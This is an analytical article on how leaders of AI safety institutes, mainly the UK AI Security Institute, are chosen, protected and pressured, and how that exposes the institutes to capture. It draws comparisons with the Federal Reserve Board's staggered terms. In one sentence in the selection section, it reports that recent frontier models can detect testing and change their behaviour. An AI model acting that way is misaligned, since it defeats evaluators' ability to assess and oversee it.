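# Leadership succession and resistance to capture in independent AI safety institutions

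## The institutions, their leaders and the ways to control them

Independent AI safety institutions test, assess or oversee advanced artificial intelligence without taking orders from the companies that build it. Most are young. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, in The Indian Express, lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. A few people in each institution decide what to examine, what to publish and whom to hire. Leadership succession is the set of written or customary rules by which those people gain, keep, lose and hand on their posts. Anyone who can manipulate those rules can steer the institution without interfering with its tests directly.

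### Four kinds of body

Government institutes are part of a ministry and test models for the state. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ministers renamed in February 2025, is one of the largest. Its US counterpart, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, is much smaller. AISI's staff try to make a model do dangerous things, such as explain how to produce anthrax, and then tell the developer (the company that built the model) what they found. AISI cannot approve or ban anything, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports. Its influence comes from learning things early and publishing some of them.

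*Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's June 2026 job advert for a new head, describes the director and the chief research officer as "equal co-leaders" of about 200 staff. The research officer leads on scientific direction, and so presumably has most of the say over which tests to run. The director leads on policy, national security and operations, and deals with ministers and developers. The advert doesn't specify which of them has the final say on publication. The director is expected to keep developers cooperative while "maintaining independence", which plainly means independence from developers, since the director is a civil servant who advises ministers. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, gave the reason for this independence in an interview carried by The Indian Express: "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework."

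The members of an international scientific panel review evidence that others have produced and agree on a text about it. They usually do no testing themselves. The main example is the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose members are subject to approval by states. A chair or two co-chairs lead the work, and their power comes from setting the agenda, choosing the lead authors and wording the summary. They need to be independent of governments, including those that nominated them, and of the developers who employ many of the leading experts.

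A trust or a non-profit board oversees some developers. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors, and a non-profit controls OpenAI. The trustees or directors lead as a group. They decide who sits on the company's board and so, in principle, whether a chief executive stays or a risky release goes ahead. They seldom run tests or publish results. They should be independent of investors, who want a return, and of the managers under them.

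Private evaluators test models from outside both government and the developer. A well-known example is METR, a Californian non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can finish on their own. The head of such a body decides which developers to work with, whom to hire and what to publish, though developers often limit publication as a condition of access. Independence here means independence from the companies that own the models and may also pay for the work. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a larger role for private bodies, in which governments would set the goals and private regulators would find the technical means of reaching them. Clark co-founded the AI developer Anthropic, so he may have an interest in whether regulation is put into private hands. Verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to assess AI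 systems independently of developers, rest on a similar idea.

### What counts as capture

Scholars have studied capture mostly in regulators of ordinary industries. Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defines it broadly as the process by which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". This definition seems too broad, because a developer that persuaded a tester to drop a badly designed test would count as having captured the tester. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) uses a narrower definition from Carpenter and Moss, in which the regulator advances the interests of the industry, or of some other special interest, instead of the public's.

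That definition still covers only regulators, and none of the four kinds of body above is a regulator. For all four, capture is lasting control of a body's decisions by an outside actor or a group of insiders, against the purpose the body was set up for. Losing one argument is therefore not capture, and neither is a minister setting priorities for an institute whose job is to inform ministers. The last part of the definition is the hardest to apply, because a body's purpose can change. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) records that AISI's remit changed twice in 15 months, moving from AI safety in general towards national security and dropping bias and discrimination. *Brainrot* (2026) compares this sort of choice to capture, since whoever defines the problem influences what gets attention. But the government that had set AISI's purpose changed it openly, so "capture"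 is probably the wrong word.

Pressure and contestation can both be mistaken for capture. Pressure is a demand, such as one made in a minister's phone call or implied by a developer's hint that it may stop cooperating. The leader can refuse, so a demand alone doesn't show whether the leader complied. Contestation is a dispute over who rightly holds the post, as when a board names one successor and a ministry names another. Work may stop because nobody knows who has the authority to approve it, even though neither claimant has given in to anyone. Control begins when the outside party routinely gets its way, often without having to ask.

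None of this requires corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. *Both eyes open* (2023) describes a likelier route. The people with the skills to regulate an industry often also have the skills and contacts to work in it, and they can come to share the industry's view of the risks. The AI Security Institute's own list of leaders in mid-2026, for example, included a chief technology officer who had led the governance team at OpenAI, and a chief scientist and a research director whose past posts between them included leading teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their past jobs prove nothing about their judgement, and an institute without such people could hardly test the models.

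A state, an industry or its own insiders can capture an AI safety institution, and a defence against one of them often helps another. An institute funded by a government grant can antagonise developers more easily than it can antagonise the treasury. If it leaves government and charges clients instead, it becomes dependent on them. Appointments involve similar trade-offs. In 2025 AISI took an interim director from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The appointee was a career official with no obvious tie to a developer, but the appointment appeared to cement the institute's focus on national security, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. A self-appointing board, whose sitting members choose their successors, keeps ministers and investors out but leaves nobody outside with an ordinary way to correct the board if it becomes complacent.

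Those who seek to capture an institution can also work together. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that critics of the US testing centre's new ties to the White House fear officials could mute its findings to suit the technology industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that a far greater number of other special interests would also try to sway a central AI regulator, and proposes private governance instead. *Both eyes open* offers some support, arguing that many private regulators with overlapping duties are harder to capture than a single public one. However, the paper does not model capture, and it concedes that the rewards of being first to market could let a company pay a lenient regulator more than a government would.

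### Points of attack

Someone who wants a different decision can argue about the decision, but it is often easier to target the person who makes it or the post that person holds. There are seven main ways to do this. Most of the British examples below are ordinary administration, which is part of why capture is hard to recognise.

1. Selection. The appointing authority, meaning whoever has the final say on who fills the post, can pick a person who will not need telling. AISI's advert promises a fair and open competition on merit under civil-service rules.
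2. Non-renewal. A leader who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. AISI's director has no protected term at all: the advert gives a minimum stay of three years, then explains that this is an expectation which binds neither side.
3. Removal, either at will, where nobody has to state a reason, or for cause, where the rules list the grounds (misconduct or incapacity, for example). The threat can do as much as the act.
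4. Leaving the post empty. An acting leader, who holds the job temporarily and without the ordinary appointment, is easy to replace and badly placed to start a quarrel. AISI had an interim director from autumn 2025 until August 2026, when, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports, Henry de Zoete took over, a government adviser who had helped to set the institute up.
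5. Moving the reporting line, so that the same leader with the same title has a different superior. The US administration planned this for three senior officials of the US testing centre in October 2026, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.
6. Abolishing or renaming the body. This is one form of override, the power of others to amend, suspend or dissolve a body's authority without its consent. AISI has no statute, so a ministerial decision was enough to found it and another to rename it. UKTN also describes the department that housed it as "now scrapped".
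7. Cutting money or access. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI as part of its annual budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and a later budget can take away what this one gave. Access is more fragile still, because developers grant it under voluntary agreements. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was done. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was by then testing the latest models, but he granted that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

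### Independence on paper and in fact

Formal independence is the protection a body has in law, charter or contract. Actual independence is the extent to which it makes decisions without direction from those it should be independent of. A body can have either without the other.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has very little formal independence. It describes itself as a directorate of a ministry, and until the end of September 2026 its chief technology officer was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Yet it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, according to The Indian Express. This is decent evidence that AISI is independent of developers in practice,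 but weaker evidence that it is independent of ministers, because a flaw in an American company's product need not embarrass a British government. Rost also notes that when a developer refuses access, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public, so outsiders cannot see from the record which tests were prevented.

The European Union's AI Act shows the opposite mismatch. It provides for an elaborate set of supervisory bodies, but by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had designated both of the national authorities it requires, on Rost's figures. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites under treaty, lies somewhere between. Its inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and Rost rates its accountability as strong, while finding that the politics of the UN Security Council constrain its independence. (These ratings are one analyst's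 judgements, as Rost says openly.)

Written protections matter most when an institution loses political support. Rost warns that nothing would replace AISI if that happened. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a US House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the testing centre into law. A statute makes a body harder to abolish, but does not by itself protect the person in charge.

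### The case for being able to remove a leader

A leader whom nobody can dismiss answers to nobody. Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which Rost uses, has three conditions: others can see what the office-holder does, a competent body can demand reasons, and that body can impose consequences if the reasons are poor. Without the third condition, meeting the first two becomes voluntary. The head of a testing institute might publish a careless result that ruins a company, release details that help an attacker, or fill the staff with friends. If nobody had the power to remove the head, the only remedies would be to wait for the term to end or to abolish the institute.

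There is also a strong democratic argument against giving leaders unlimited protection from removal. Hadfield and Clark observe that many of the choices in regulating AI are "deeply value-laden" and not technocratic. One such choice is how much risk to accept from a new model. Voters can dismiss a minister who gets this wrong, but they cannot dismiss an expert with tenure. The argument is weaker as a case for letting whichever minister or company dislikes a finding remove a leader at will. Someone must be able to impose consequences, but it need not be the party that the finding embarrasses. Most of the design questions about leadership concern who should hold this power and on what grounds they may use it.

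### An unwelcome test result

Suppose a government institute has tested a new model from the country's favourite developer and found that the model can help an amateur shut down a water utility. The institute is due to publish its report in ten days. The minister has just promised the developer's investors favourable business conditions.

Dismissing the director is the conspicuous way for a minister to stop a report. If the director can be removed at will, the minister needs no reason, and the deputy who then has to sign the report knows the director was dismissed over it. Dismissal may still not stop the report, because the draft exists, a dozen people have read it, and dismissed directors talk to reporters.

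Governments and developers can delay or block an AI safety institute's unwelcome findings in several ways. If the director's term is about to end, the minister can withhold renewal until the institute has "reviewed" its findings. If the director has already left, an acting head who wants the job may leave the decision to a permanent appointee, whom the government may be slow to name. The government can also move the institute under the trade ministry, where a new superior has to approve publications and can ask for more checks, or merge it into a new agency for AI growth, which has a different remit and no duty to publish the institute's drafts. The treasury can withhold money for the final round of tests. The developer can withdraw the model and then say, truthfully, that nobody has confirmed the result on the version it plans to sell.

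All of these methods require someone to act, or deliberately delay, while the report is under consideration, and an inquiry could later ask who did it and why. The choice of director can have the same effect without anyone intervening at that stage. Suppose that two years earlier the appointing authority had two good candidates and preferred the one who thought that findings of this kind belong in a private letter to the developer. That director sincerely believes this, writes the letter and never commissions a public report. An inquiry would find a properly run competition and a copy of the letter.

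## Selecting a leader: nomination, vetting and confirmation

Selecting a director takes four steps: writing the job description, listing candidates, removing names from the list and making the final choice. A different person may handle each step. An outsider who wants a compliant institute can try to influence any of these people, and the early steps attract much less attention than the final choice.

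### How a selection works

The search for a leader usually begins with criteria, and whoever writes them chooses the type of person who will be appointed. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute required candidates for director to have run a complex, high-profile organisation and advised ministers or people of similar rank. They also needed a strong understanding of AI systems or a "demonstrable ability to rapidly acquire" expertise. These criteria admit a career official or political adviser with no technical background but exclude most researchers. Requiring ten years of published work on machine learning would also have been defensible, and would have had roughly the opposite effect.

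The next step is to draw up a list of candidates. For this post, applicants put themselves forward with a two-page CV and a statement of up to 750 words, and the department sifted them against the criteria. Those on the shortlist faced a "fireside chat", a take-home task, an exercise with staff and finally a panel interview. The first three only gave the panel topics to ask about, and nobody could pass or fail them, so the panel kept nearly all the discretion.

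Vetting came last, after the panel had made its choice. The successful candidate had to pass criminal-record and security checks before taking up the post, which gave the people who ran those checks a veto over the panel's decision. Applicants who thought the process unfair could complain to the department and then to the Civil Service Commission, which oversees recruitment on merit.

The advert doesn't say who made the final decision, but it identifies the "vacancy holder", the official whose vacancy it was, as the ministry's director general for emerging technology and AI. That was Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director until 2025. This put an earlier director in a good position to influence the choice of a later one. The arrangement isn't improper, and a former head knows what the job requires, but insiders can keep control of an institution this way without any formal right to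 appoint their successors.

### Four ways to choose

Appointment by a single minister is quick and makes it clear who is responsible for a bad choice. It keeps out anyone the minister distrusts, which may include a developer's favourite, but a developer that wants to influence the choice has only one person to persuade. The typical failure is that the minister selects for loyalty. The minister can do this without asking any improper questions, by not approaching candidates with a record of embarrassing governments.

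Open competition under civil-service rules is better at keeping out unqualified friends, because they have to beat other applicants on published criteria. It does little to stop a department from writing the criteria with one person in mind or filling the panel with people who think alike. Ministers and senior officials can also avoid open competition for a while by making an interim appointment.

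An independent nominating panel, rather than the minister, chooses the candidates. For a seat on the High Court of England and Wales, for instance, the Judicial Appointments Commission puts forward one name, and the Lord Chancellor (the justice minister) must give written reasons to refuse it or send it back. A minister's friend can therefore be appointed only if the panel also favours them. This safeguard is weaker if the minister appoints the panellists, because the minister can then fill the panel with allies a year before the vacancy arises, when few people are watching. An AI institute has a further difficulty, because a panel competent to judge the candidates would probably consist largely of people who have worked with developers.

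In a two-stage appointment, one body nominates a leader and another confirms them, so anyone who wants to capture the post must win over both. The United States fills many senior posts this way, with the president nominating and the Senate confirming. This tends to exclude candidates whom either side finds intolerable, but it also lets the confirming side bargain for changes to the institution. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators announced that they would not confirm anyone, of either party, to head the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau until Congress weakened the post. The Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. Such a deadlock benefits anyone who wants the institution to have no leader, so the value of two-stage appointment depends on the rule for what happens while the post is vacant.

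A weaker version lets the second body question the candidate but not veto the appointment. House of Commons committees question the government's preferred candidates for some public posts, but ministers may appoint them whatever the committee concludes. A hearing can expose a candidate who doesn't know the subject or whose shareholdings create a conflict of interest, but a minister willing to accept brief bad publicity can still make the appointment.

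### Who has led the UK AI Security Institute

The British government does not have to follow any of these designs when it fills the top posts at AISI, apart from the general civil-service rules on recruitment. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. AISI has no statute, so no law specifies which leaders it must have or who chooses them.

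AISI's position within government has also changed. It began in 2023 as a taskforce, and the UK government made it a permanent institute through a press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In July 2026 the new government of Andy Burnham abolished AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AI policy and "engagement with" AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that responsibility for the institute itself was to move there too. At the end of November the institute's website still listed it under DSIT.

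Ministers chose the first chair directly. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced in June 2023 that Hogarth, a technology investor, would report to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The announcement praises his experience and connections but mentions no competition. It compares the taskforce to Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, which had the authority to make decisions quickly. Speed was a fair reason for a direct appointment at the time, since the government was due to host the first global AI safety summit later that year. Hogarth's first term ran for 18 months. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register last updated in February 2025, gives 9 December 2025 as the end of his second.

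In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, until then AISI's chief technology officer, would become vice-chair. The announcement does not name a chair or describe how the vice-chair was selected.

The directors have mostly come from inside government. Ilott was a career official who had been a deputy principal private secretary in the prime minister's office, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. In August 2025 he moved up to a post supervising AISI, and Adam Beaumont, from GCHQ, replaced him as interim director. AISI confirmed Beaumont's appointment only after Transformer asked about it, the month after he started work. Nobody outside government had a chance to debate beforehand whether an intelligence official should be in charge.

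Henry de Zoete, the government adviser who became director in August 2026, had earlier founded a start-up that helped households with their bills. UKTN reported his appointment without saying whether he was chosen through the competition described above, which had opened in June. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. The UK government's official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, shows that this was largely an internal promotion, as he had been head of safety in the original taskforce and then deputy director of the institute's research unit.

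De Zoete and Burnikell seem to hold the top posts now. The institute's website attributes their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 30 November, to "AISI's Directors". Five months earlier, the job advert had described the director and the chief research officer as the equal co-leaders. "Directors" may be a loose term here, but if the government has rearranged the leadership, it didn't need anyone's permission.

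AISI's selection process therefore offers some protection against developers but very little against ministers. A developer would have trouble placing a nominee among officials and advisers whom the government already knows. The prime minister can easily influence who runs the institute, and he can also influence what it publishes. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* states that Burnham asked AISI to publish the November letter briefing him on the growing risks. That request favoured openness, but a different prime minister could have kept the briefing private.

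### Experts who have worked for developers

Governments could avoid most conflicts of interest by appointing people with no connection to the industry, but too few of these people understand the technology. Rost's comparison of AI oversight arrangements suggests why. Anyone with statistical training could assess COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, if its owner allowed access. Recent frontier models are harder to assess because they can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rost argues that oversight requires someone who can evaluate the system independently. The people best able to do this often learned how at a developer, and many of them were paid partly in its shares. AISI offered its next director between £100,000 and £162,500 a year, which is unlikely to draw many of them away while they are still earning at a developer.

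Among AISI's own leaders, Leung had been governance lead at OpenAI (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*) and Hogarth owned part of Anthropic. A flat ban on anyone who has worked for or invested in a developer would have excluded both. Such a ban is the easiest rule to enforce, because a CV and a list of shareholdings settle most cases, and it deals with old friendships as well as money. But it would leave an institute choosing between academics, some of whom take developers' grants, and generalists who have to rely on their technical staff. Those staff may well have come from developers, in which case the ban would only move the conflicts of interest from the leader to them.

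Divestment lets an institution appoint an expert while removing the expert's financial conflict of interest. Hogarth's terms are the best-documented example in this field. According to DSIT, he sold his holdings in Anthropic and in two other companies within the taskforce's scope, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, which the ministry considered out of scope, and arranged to make no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI. The sale price was the shares' value on the day he became chair, regardless of their value when he sold them. If a holding was worth £1 million on appointment and £3 million at the sale, the chair would receive £1 million and so would have no reason to hope that the institute's findings would raise the price. The buyer would pay £2 million less than the shares were worth, and the register does not list the buyers.

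The UK government used looser terms for another appointee. The permanent secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant, could decide whether the appointee kept any gain made after the term began. The appointee agreed to use "reasonable endeavours" to sell a stake in Faculty as soon as reasonably possible, and to leave certain larger fund holdings unchanged. These terms are easier for a candidate to accept, since a shareholder may not be able to sell shares in a private company on demand, but they leave more to the judgement of one official.

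Recusal means keeping the job and the interest but standing aside from decisions that affect that interest. Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, his venture capital fund, and agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope. He would also stand aside from government procurement involving companies in which he had an interest. Recusal works well for purchases and contracts but badly for the main business of a testing institute, where a handful of developers account for most of the important decisions. A head recused from all matters involving OpenAI would miss a large part of the job, and the deputy would have to lead the institute on some of its most important decisions.

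A cooling-off period is a required wait between jobs. It can apply before an appointment, so that a researcher leaves a developer a year or two before testing its models, or afterwards, so that a director can't negotiate a job with a developer while writing a report on it. Munby (2023), in a letter to a House of Lords committee, says that Hogarth would be subject to the government's standard business appointment rules when his term ended. These rules can delay or restrict the jobs people take after leaving government. A wait afterwards seems necessary to the public, though a nuisance to employers, and it doesn't reduce the institute's expertise. A wait beforehand reduces it considerably, because someone who left a developer two years ago may know little about how it trains its current models.

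The effectiveness of all these rules depends on who checks compliance. In Hogarth's case, Sarah Munby, then DSIT's permanent secretary, reviewed his holdings and signed a joint statement with him setting out the remedies. She refused to publish the statement because she considered it commercially sensitive. Four months after he started, she wrote that they "are putting in place" remedies for each holding. The public register later named the companies, so outsiders could eventually check the main points. It would have been better to finish the vetting before the announcement, because a ministry that has already celebrated an appointment is in a poor position to judge whether it was a mistake.

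Financial rules also miss conflicts between two public jobs. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), for example, linked Leung's second job, as the prime minister's adviser, to economic growth and to unlocking the benefits of AI. She might have managed both jobs well, but a technology chief who finds a dangerous flaw in a model while also advising on how to attract AI investment has a conflict that selling shares would not remove.

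### The European Union's AI Office and its scientific panel

The European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the office in 2024 inside one of its own departments, not as an independent agency. A senior Commission official runs it, and outside experts advise it in a separate role. The Commission fills such senior posts under its ordinary staff rules, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states vote on the choice. The first head, Lucilla Sioli, already ran the Commission's directorate for AI and digital industry. Like AISI in Britain, the office depends on the executive, but it has legal powers over developers that AISI lacks.

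The outside experts form a scientific panel under Article 68 of the AI Act. They advise the office on enforcement and can formally alert it to a model that poses a risk across the Union. An implementing regulation of March 2025 allows up to 60 experts, who serve renewable 24-month terms. The Commission selects them through an open call. It must seek current scientific or technical expertise and try to balance gender and geography fairly, but states do not approve each expert, although they do for the UN's scientific panel on AI.

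The conflict rules are stricter than those for AISI's chair. Experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, take instructions from no one, and make a declaration of interests, which the Commission publishes. Recusal is also much more practical for one of 60 experts than for a single leader, because many others can take the case.

This protects the panel quite well against developers, but less well against the Commission, which chooses the people who may later tell it that its own office has overlooked a dangerous model. A Commission that wanted a quiet panel could pick careful, qualified scholars who own no shares but dislike raising alarms, and their public declarations would show nothing wrong.

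### What governments do when they cannot dismiss

In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik tested whether governments offset agencies' legal independence through the people they appoint. He collected data on about 700 top appointments made between 1996 and 2013 to more than 100 regulatory agencies in 16 West European countries. He recorded whether each appointee had ties to a political party and whether that party was in government at the time, then compared these ties with each agency's legal independence.

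Ennser-Jedenastik found that people with ties to a governing party were much more likely to get the top job at agencies with more formal independence. This is probably because the appointment is a minister's only chance to influence a regulator whom the minister cannot later instruct or dismiss. Ministers who keep those powers have less need to appoint an ally.

The study doesn't prove that independence caused the partisan appointments, because governments may give the most legal protection to agencies in contentious industries and also care most about who runs them. Partisan appointees don't necessarily obey their party, and those with secure posts may resist it. The results also reveal little about capture by companies, since someone sympathetic to a developer need not belong to any party. But the study's 700 appointments across 16 countries are much more evidence than anyone has about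 AI institutes, and they weigh heavily against assuming that a protected term will make a post apolitical.

This makes protecting tenure alone a risky reform for AISI, because it would help a captured director as much as an independent one. Suppose Parliament gave the director a five-year term and allowed removal only for misconduct, but left the choice to ministers. The present government would have more reason to pick a sympathiser, and the next government could not remove that person.

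The same problem would be worse at the regulator that the Commons committee wants Parliament to create alongside AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, this regulator could pause high-risk training and prohibit a model's deployment. Ministers and developers would care far more about who held those powers than they do about who runs a testing institute. If Parliament protects the regulator's head from dismissal, it should restrict the appointment in the same law, for instance by having a panel that ministers don't control draw up the shortlist and by requiring a committee to approve the final choice. Otherwise ministers who could no longer dismiss the head would try to control the appointment instead.

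## Length of terms, renewal and staggering

How often ministers get to choose a leader depends on how long the term lasts, whether they can renew it and, on a board, whether all the seats open at once. Hardly any AI institute is old enough to show how much these rules matter, but central banks and industry regulators have used them for decades, and researchers have tried to measure their effects.

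### Renewable and single terms

A renewable term gives the appointing authority leverage over a leader who wants a second term. A leader who knows that a minister decides on renewal may soften an unwelcome finding without being asked. If the minister lets the term lapse anyway, the leader has not been dismissed and nobody has to give a reason.

Governments do use their power to refuse reappointment. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, collected cases in which West European governments replaced the heads of regulatory agencies for political reasons, and refusals to reappoint were by far the largest group. About three years after winning the 1997 British election, Labour declined to reappoint several regulators, including Bridgeman, the head of the Office of Fair Trading. Some observers told the press that ministers dropped him because he resisted politically inspired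 demands for inquiries, while others thought he wasn't up to the job. In Portugal, the government did not reappoint Abel Mateus as competition chief after he quarrelled with ministers over his measures against former state utilities. Outsiders find it very hard to tell an awkward regulator from a poor one, so a minister can usually blame poor performance when removing a regulator for being awkward.

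A director who serves a single long term doesn't have to please the appointing authority to win reappointment. But the authority can't keep an excellent director, a bad appointment lasts longer, and the director has less incentive to work hard in the final years. For AI institutes, the most serious problem is probably that a director who must leave at 45 will need another job, and the best-paid offers are likely to come from AI developers. A single term can therefore make a director less dependent on the appointing authority while giving them more reason to please developers. Cooling-off periods reduce this risk but deter some candidates.

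As a compromise, a law could allow one renewal but leave the decision to a parliamentary committee or an independent panel, rather than to a minister whom the institute has embarrassed. Short renewable terms make retaliation easier. Members of the EU's scientific panel serve two-year terms, so the European Commission never has to wait long to drop an expert who has raised an inconvenient alarm.

### The arithmetic of staggered terms

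Staggered terms, in which seats open at different times, can protect a board but not a single director. A new government inherits most of the board's members and must wait before its own appointees outnumber them.

Take a board of *n* members who serve terms of *L* years, with the end dates evenly spread. One seat opens every *L/n* years. A majority is ⌊*n*/2⌋ + 1 seats, where the brackets mean "round down", so the inherited majority is gone after

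(⌊*n*/2⌋ + 1) × *L/n* years.

On a seven-member board, a majority is four seats. If staggered terms last seven years, one seat opens each year, and a government needs four years to appoint a majority. If they last 14 years, one seat opens every two years, and it needs eight. Without staggering, all seven terms would end on the same day, and the government in office at the time would choose the whole board.

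The formula gives the longest wait, because it assumes the government takes office just after a seat has opened. On a 14-year cycle, a government that arrives just before a vacancy gets its fourth seat after six years, so the average wait is seven. The formula also assumes that every member serves exactly one full term and that the government immediately fills each vacancy with its own choice. Many appointees don't vote as the government wants, so appointing a majority gives it only a good chance of control.

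People also leave early. Suppose members resign at a constant rate *r*, so that *r* = 0.1 means that roughly one in ten leaves each year. After *t* years, a share 1 − *t/L* of the inherited terms is still running, and a share *e*^(−*rt*) of the inherited members has not resigned. Multiplying the two gives the expected share of the board that the new government still inherits:

(1 − *t/L*) × *e*^(−*rt*).

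With 14-year terms and no resignations, this share reaches one half after seven years. With *r* = 0.1 it falls below half after about 3.8 years. By then 73% of the inherited terms are still running, but only 68% of the members have stayed, and the product of the two is just under 50%. (This is an average. A particular board may turn over faster or slower.)

Resignations reduce the benefit of very long terms. If nobody resigns, doubling the term from seven years to 14 postpones the halfway point by three and a half years. With *r* = 0.1, the same change postpones it by only about 15 months.

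A single director's term can't be staggered, so only its length matters. If the term lasts *T* years, with *T* greater than 4, the chance that a given four-year government gets to fill the post is about 4/*T*. That is 80% for a five-year term, 57% for a seven-year term and 40% for a ten-year term. If the term is four years or less, every government gets to fill the post. The formula assumes that directors always serve to the end and that the term ends at a random point in the political calendar. If directors instead resign at the rate used above, and each replacement serves only the rest of the old term, the chance for a ten-year term rises from 40% to about 60%. The end date isn't really random either, since the people who draft the law can decide whether the first term ends just before or just after an election.

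### The US Federal Reserve Board

The Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the best-known body with this design. The president nominates its seven members and the Senate confirms them for 14-year terms. According to the Federal Reserve, one term expires on 31 January of every even-numbered year, and a governor who has served a full term cannot be reappointed. This arrangement is meant to insulate the board from day-to-day politics.

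Presidents take office in January of odd-numbered years, so the first scheduled vacancy comes about a year into the term. On this timetable, a one-term president fills two seats and a two-term president fills four, the last in the final year. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026) counts the governors each president has actually appointed, and the numbers are much higher.

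| President | Years in office | Terms due to expire | New governors appointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Reagan | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| George H. W. Bush | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Clinton | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| George W. Bush | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Obama | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Biden | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Gerald Ford became president in August 1974 and had appointed four of the Federal Reserve Board's seven governors by February 1976, faster than any of the other presidents. Under the schedule of staggered terms, that should have taken him at least six years.

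Resignations explain the gap. The Federal Reserve's *Board of Governors Members, 1914-Present* lists when each governor arrived and left. Governors who joined from 1990 onwards had completed 28 spells of service by November 2026. These lasted 4.7 years on average, and 25 of them ended in resignation. Including the time served by sitting governors, that is about 0.14 resignations per governor per year. At this rate, a new president can expect fewer than half of the governors they inherited to remain after a little over three years. The Conversable Economist blog post *Turnover on the Federal Reserve Board of Governors* (2014) pointed out that President Obama might appoint five of the seven governors at about the same time, which is not how the system is supposed to work.

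Early departures also undermine the ban on second terms. A replacement serves out the rest of the old term, which keeps the seats on schedule, and may then receive a full term. Jerome Powell joined in May 2012 with less than two years left on his term, and Lisa Cook was in a similar position ten years later. Each soon needed the president's favour again to stay on the board, which a 14-year term is meant to prevent. Congress could give every replacement a new 14-year term, but then the expiry dates would drift and several seats might eventually open together. The chair has a separate four-year term, which the president can renew, so the board's most powerful member also has the most reason to please the White House.

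President Trump's second term has tested the design. In November 2026 three of the seven governors were his appointees, two of them from his first term, leaving him one short of a majority. He had tried to dismiss Cook, whose term runs until 2038, but the courts had so far blocked him. The next term to expire is Powell's, in January 2028. Filling that seat would give the president a majority, but Democrats had just won control of the Senate. Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, expects them to block any nominee they consider too close to the administration. Powell could also remain after January 2028, because a governor may stay on after a term expires until a successor takes office.

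Powell's decision to stay also shows the problem with assuming a constant resignation rate. Former chairs normally leave the board, but he said in April that he was staying in the hope that the executive would go back to respecting the central bank's independence. Irwin suggests that Powell and two other governors may feel freer to leave now that the Senate can stop unsuitable replacements. If governors stay longest when they most distrust whoever would replace them, staggering works better in a crisis than the formula predicts. But this depends on particular people being willing to put off their next job, which no law can require.

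Control of a board can come from the chair's powers as well as from a majority of votes. Hindustan Times' *The Democratic surge will cap Trump’s reach at the Fed* notes that the Fed's chair sets the board's agenda and controls its senior staff. In his first five months, Kevin Warsh, the president's choice as chair, shortened the press conferences and announced fewer interest-rate meetings from 2027. By contrast, Stephen Miran, a White House adviser who held an ordinary seat until May, dissented at all six rate meetings he attended, and a colleague joined him only once. An AI institute's agenda includes which models to test and what to test them for. If a board ran such an institute, whoever chose its chair could gain a great deal of influence with one appointment, even if the other members' terms were well staggered.

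### The index of central-bank independence

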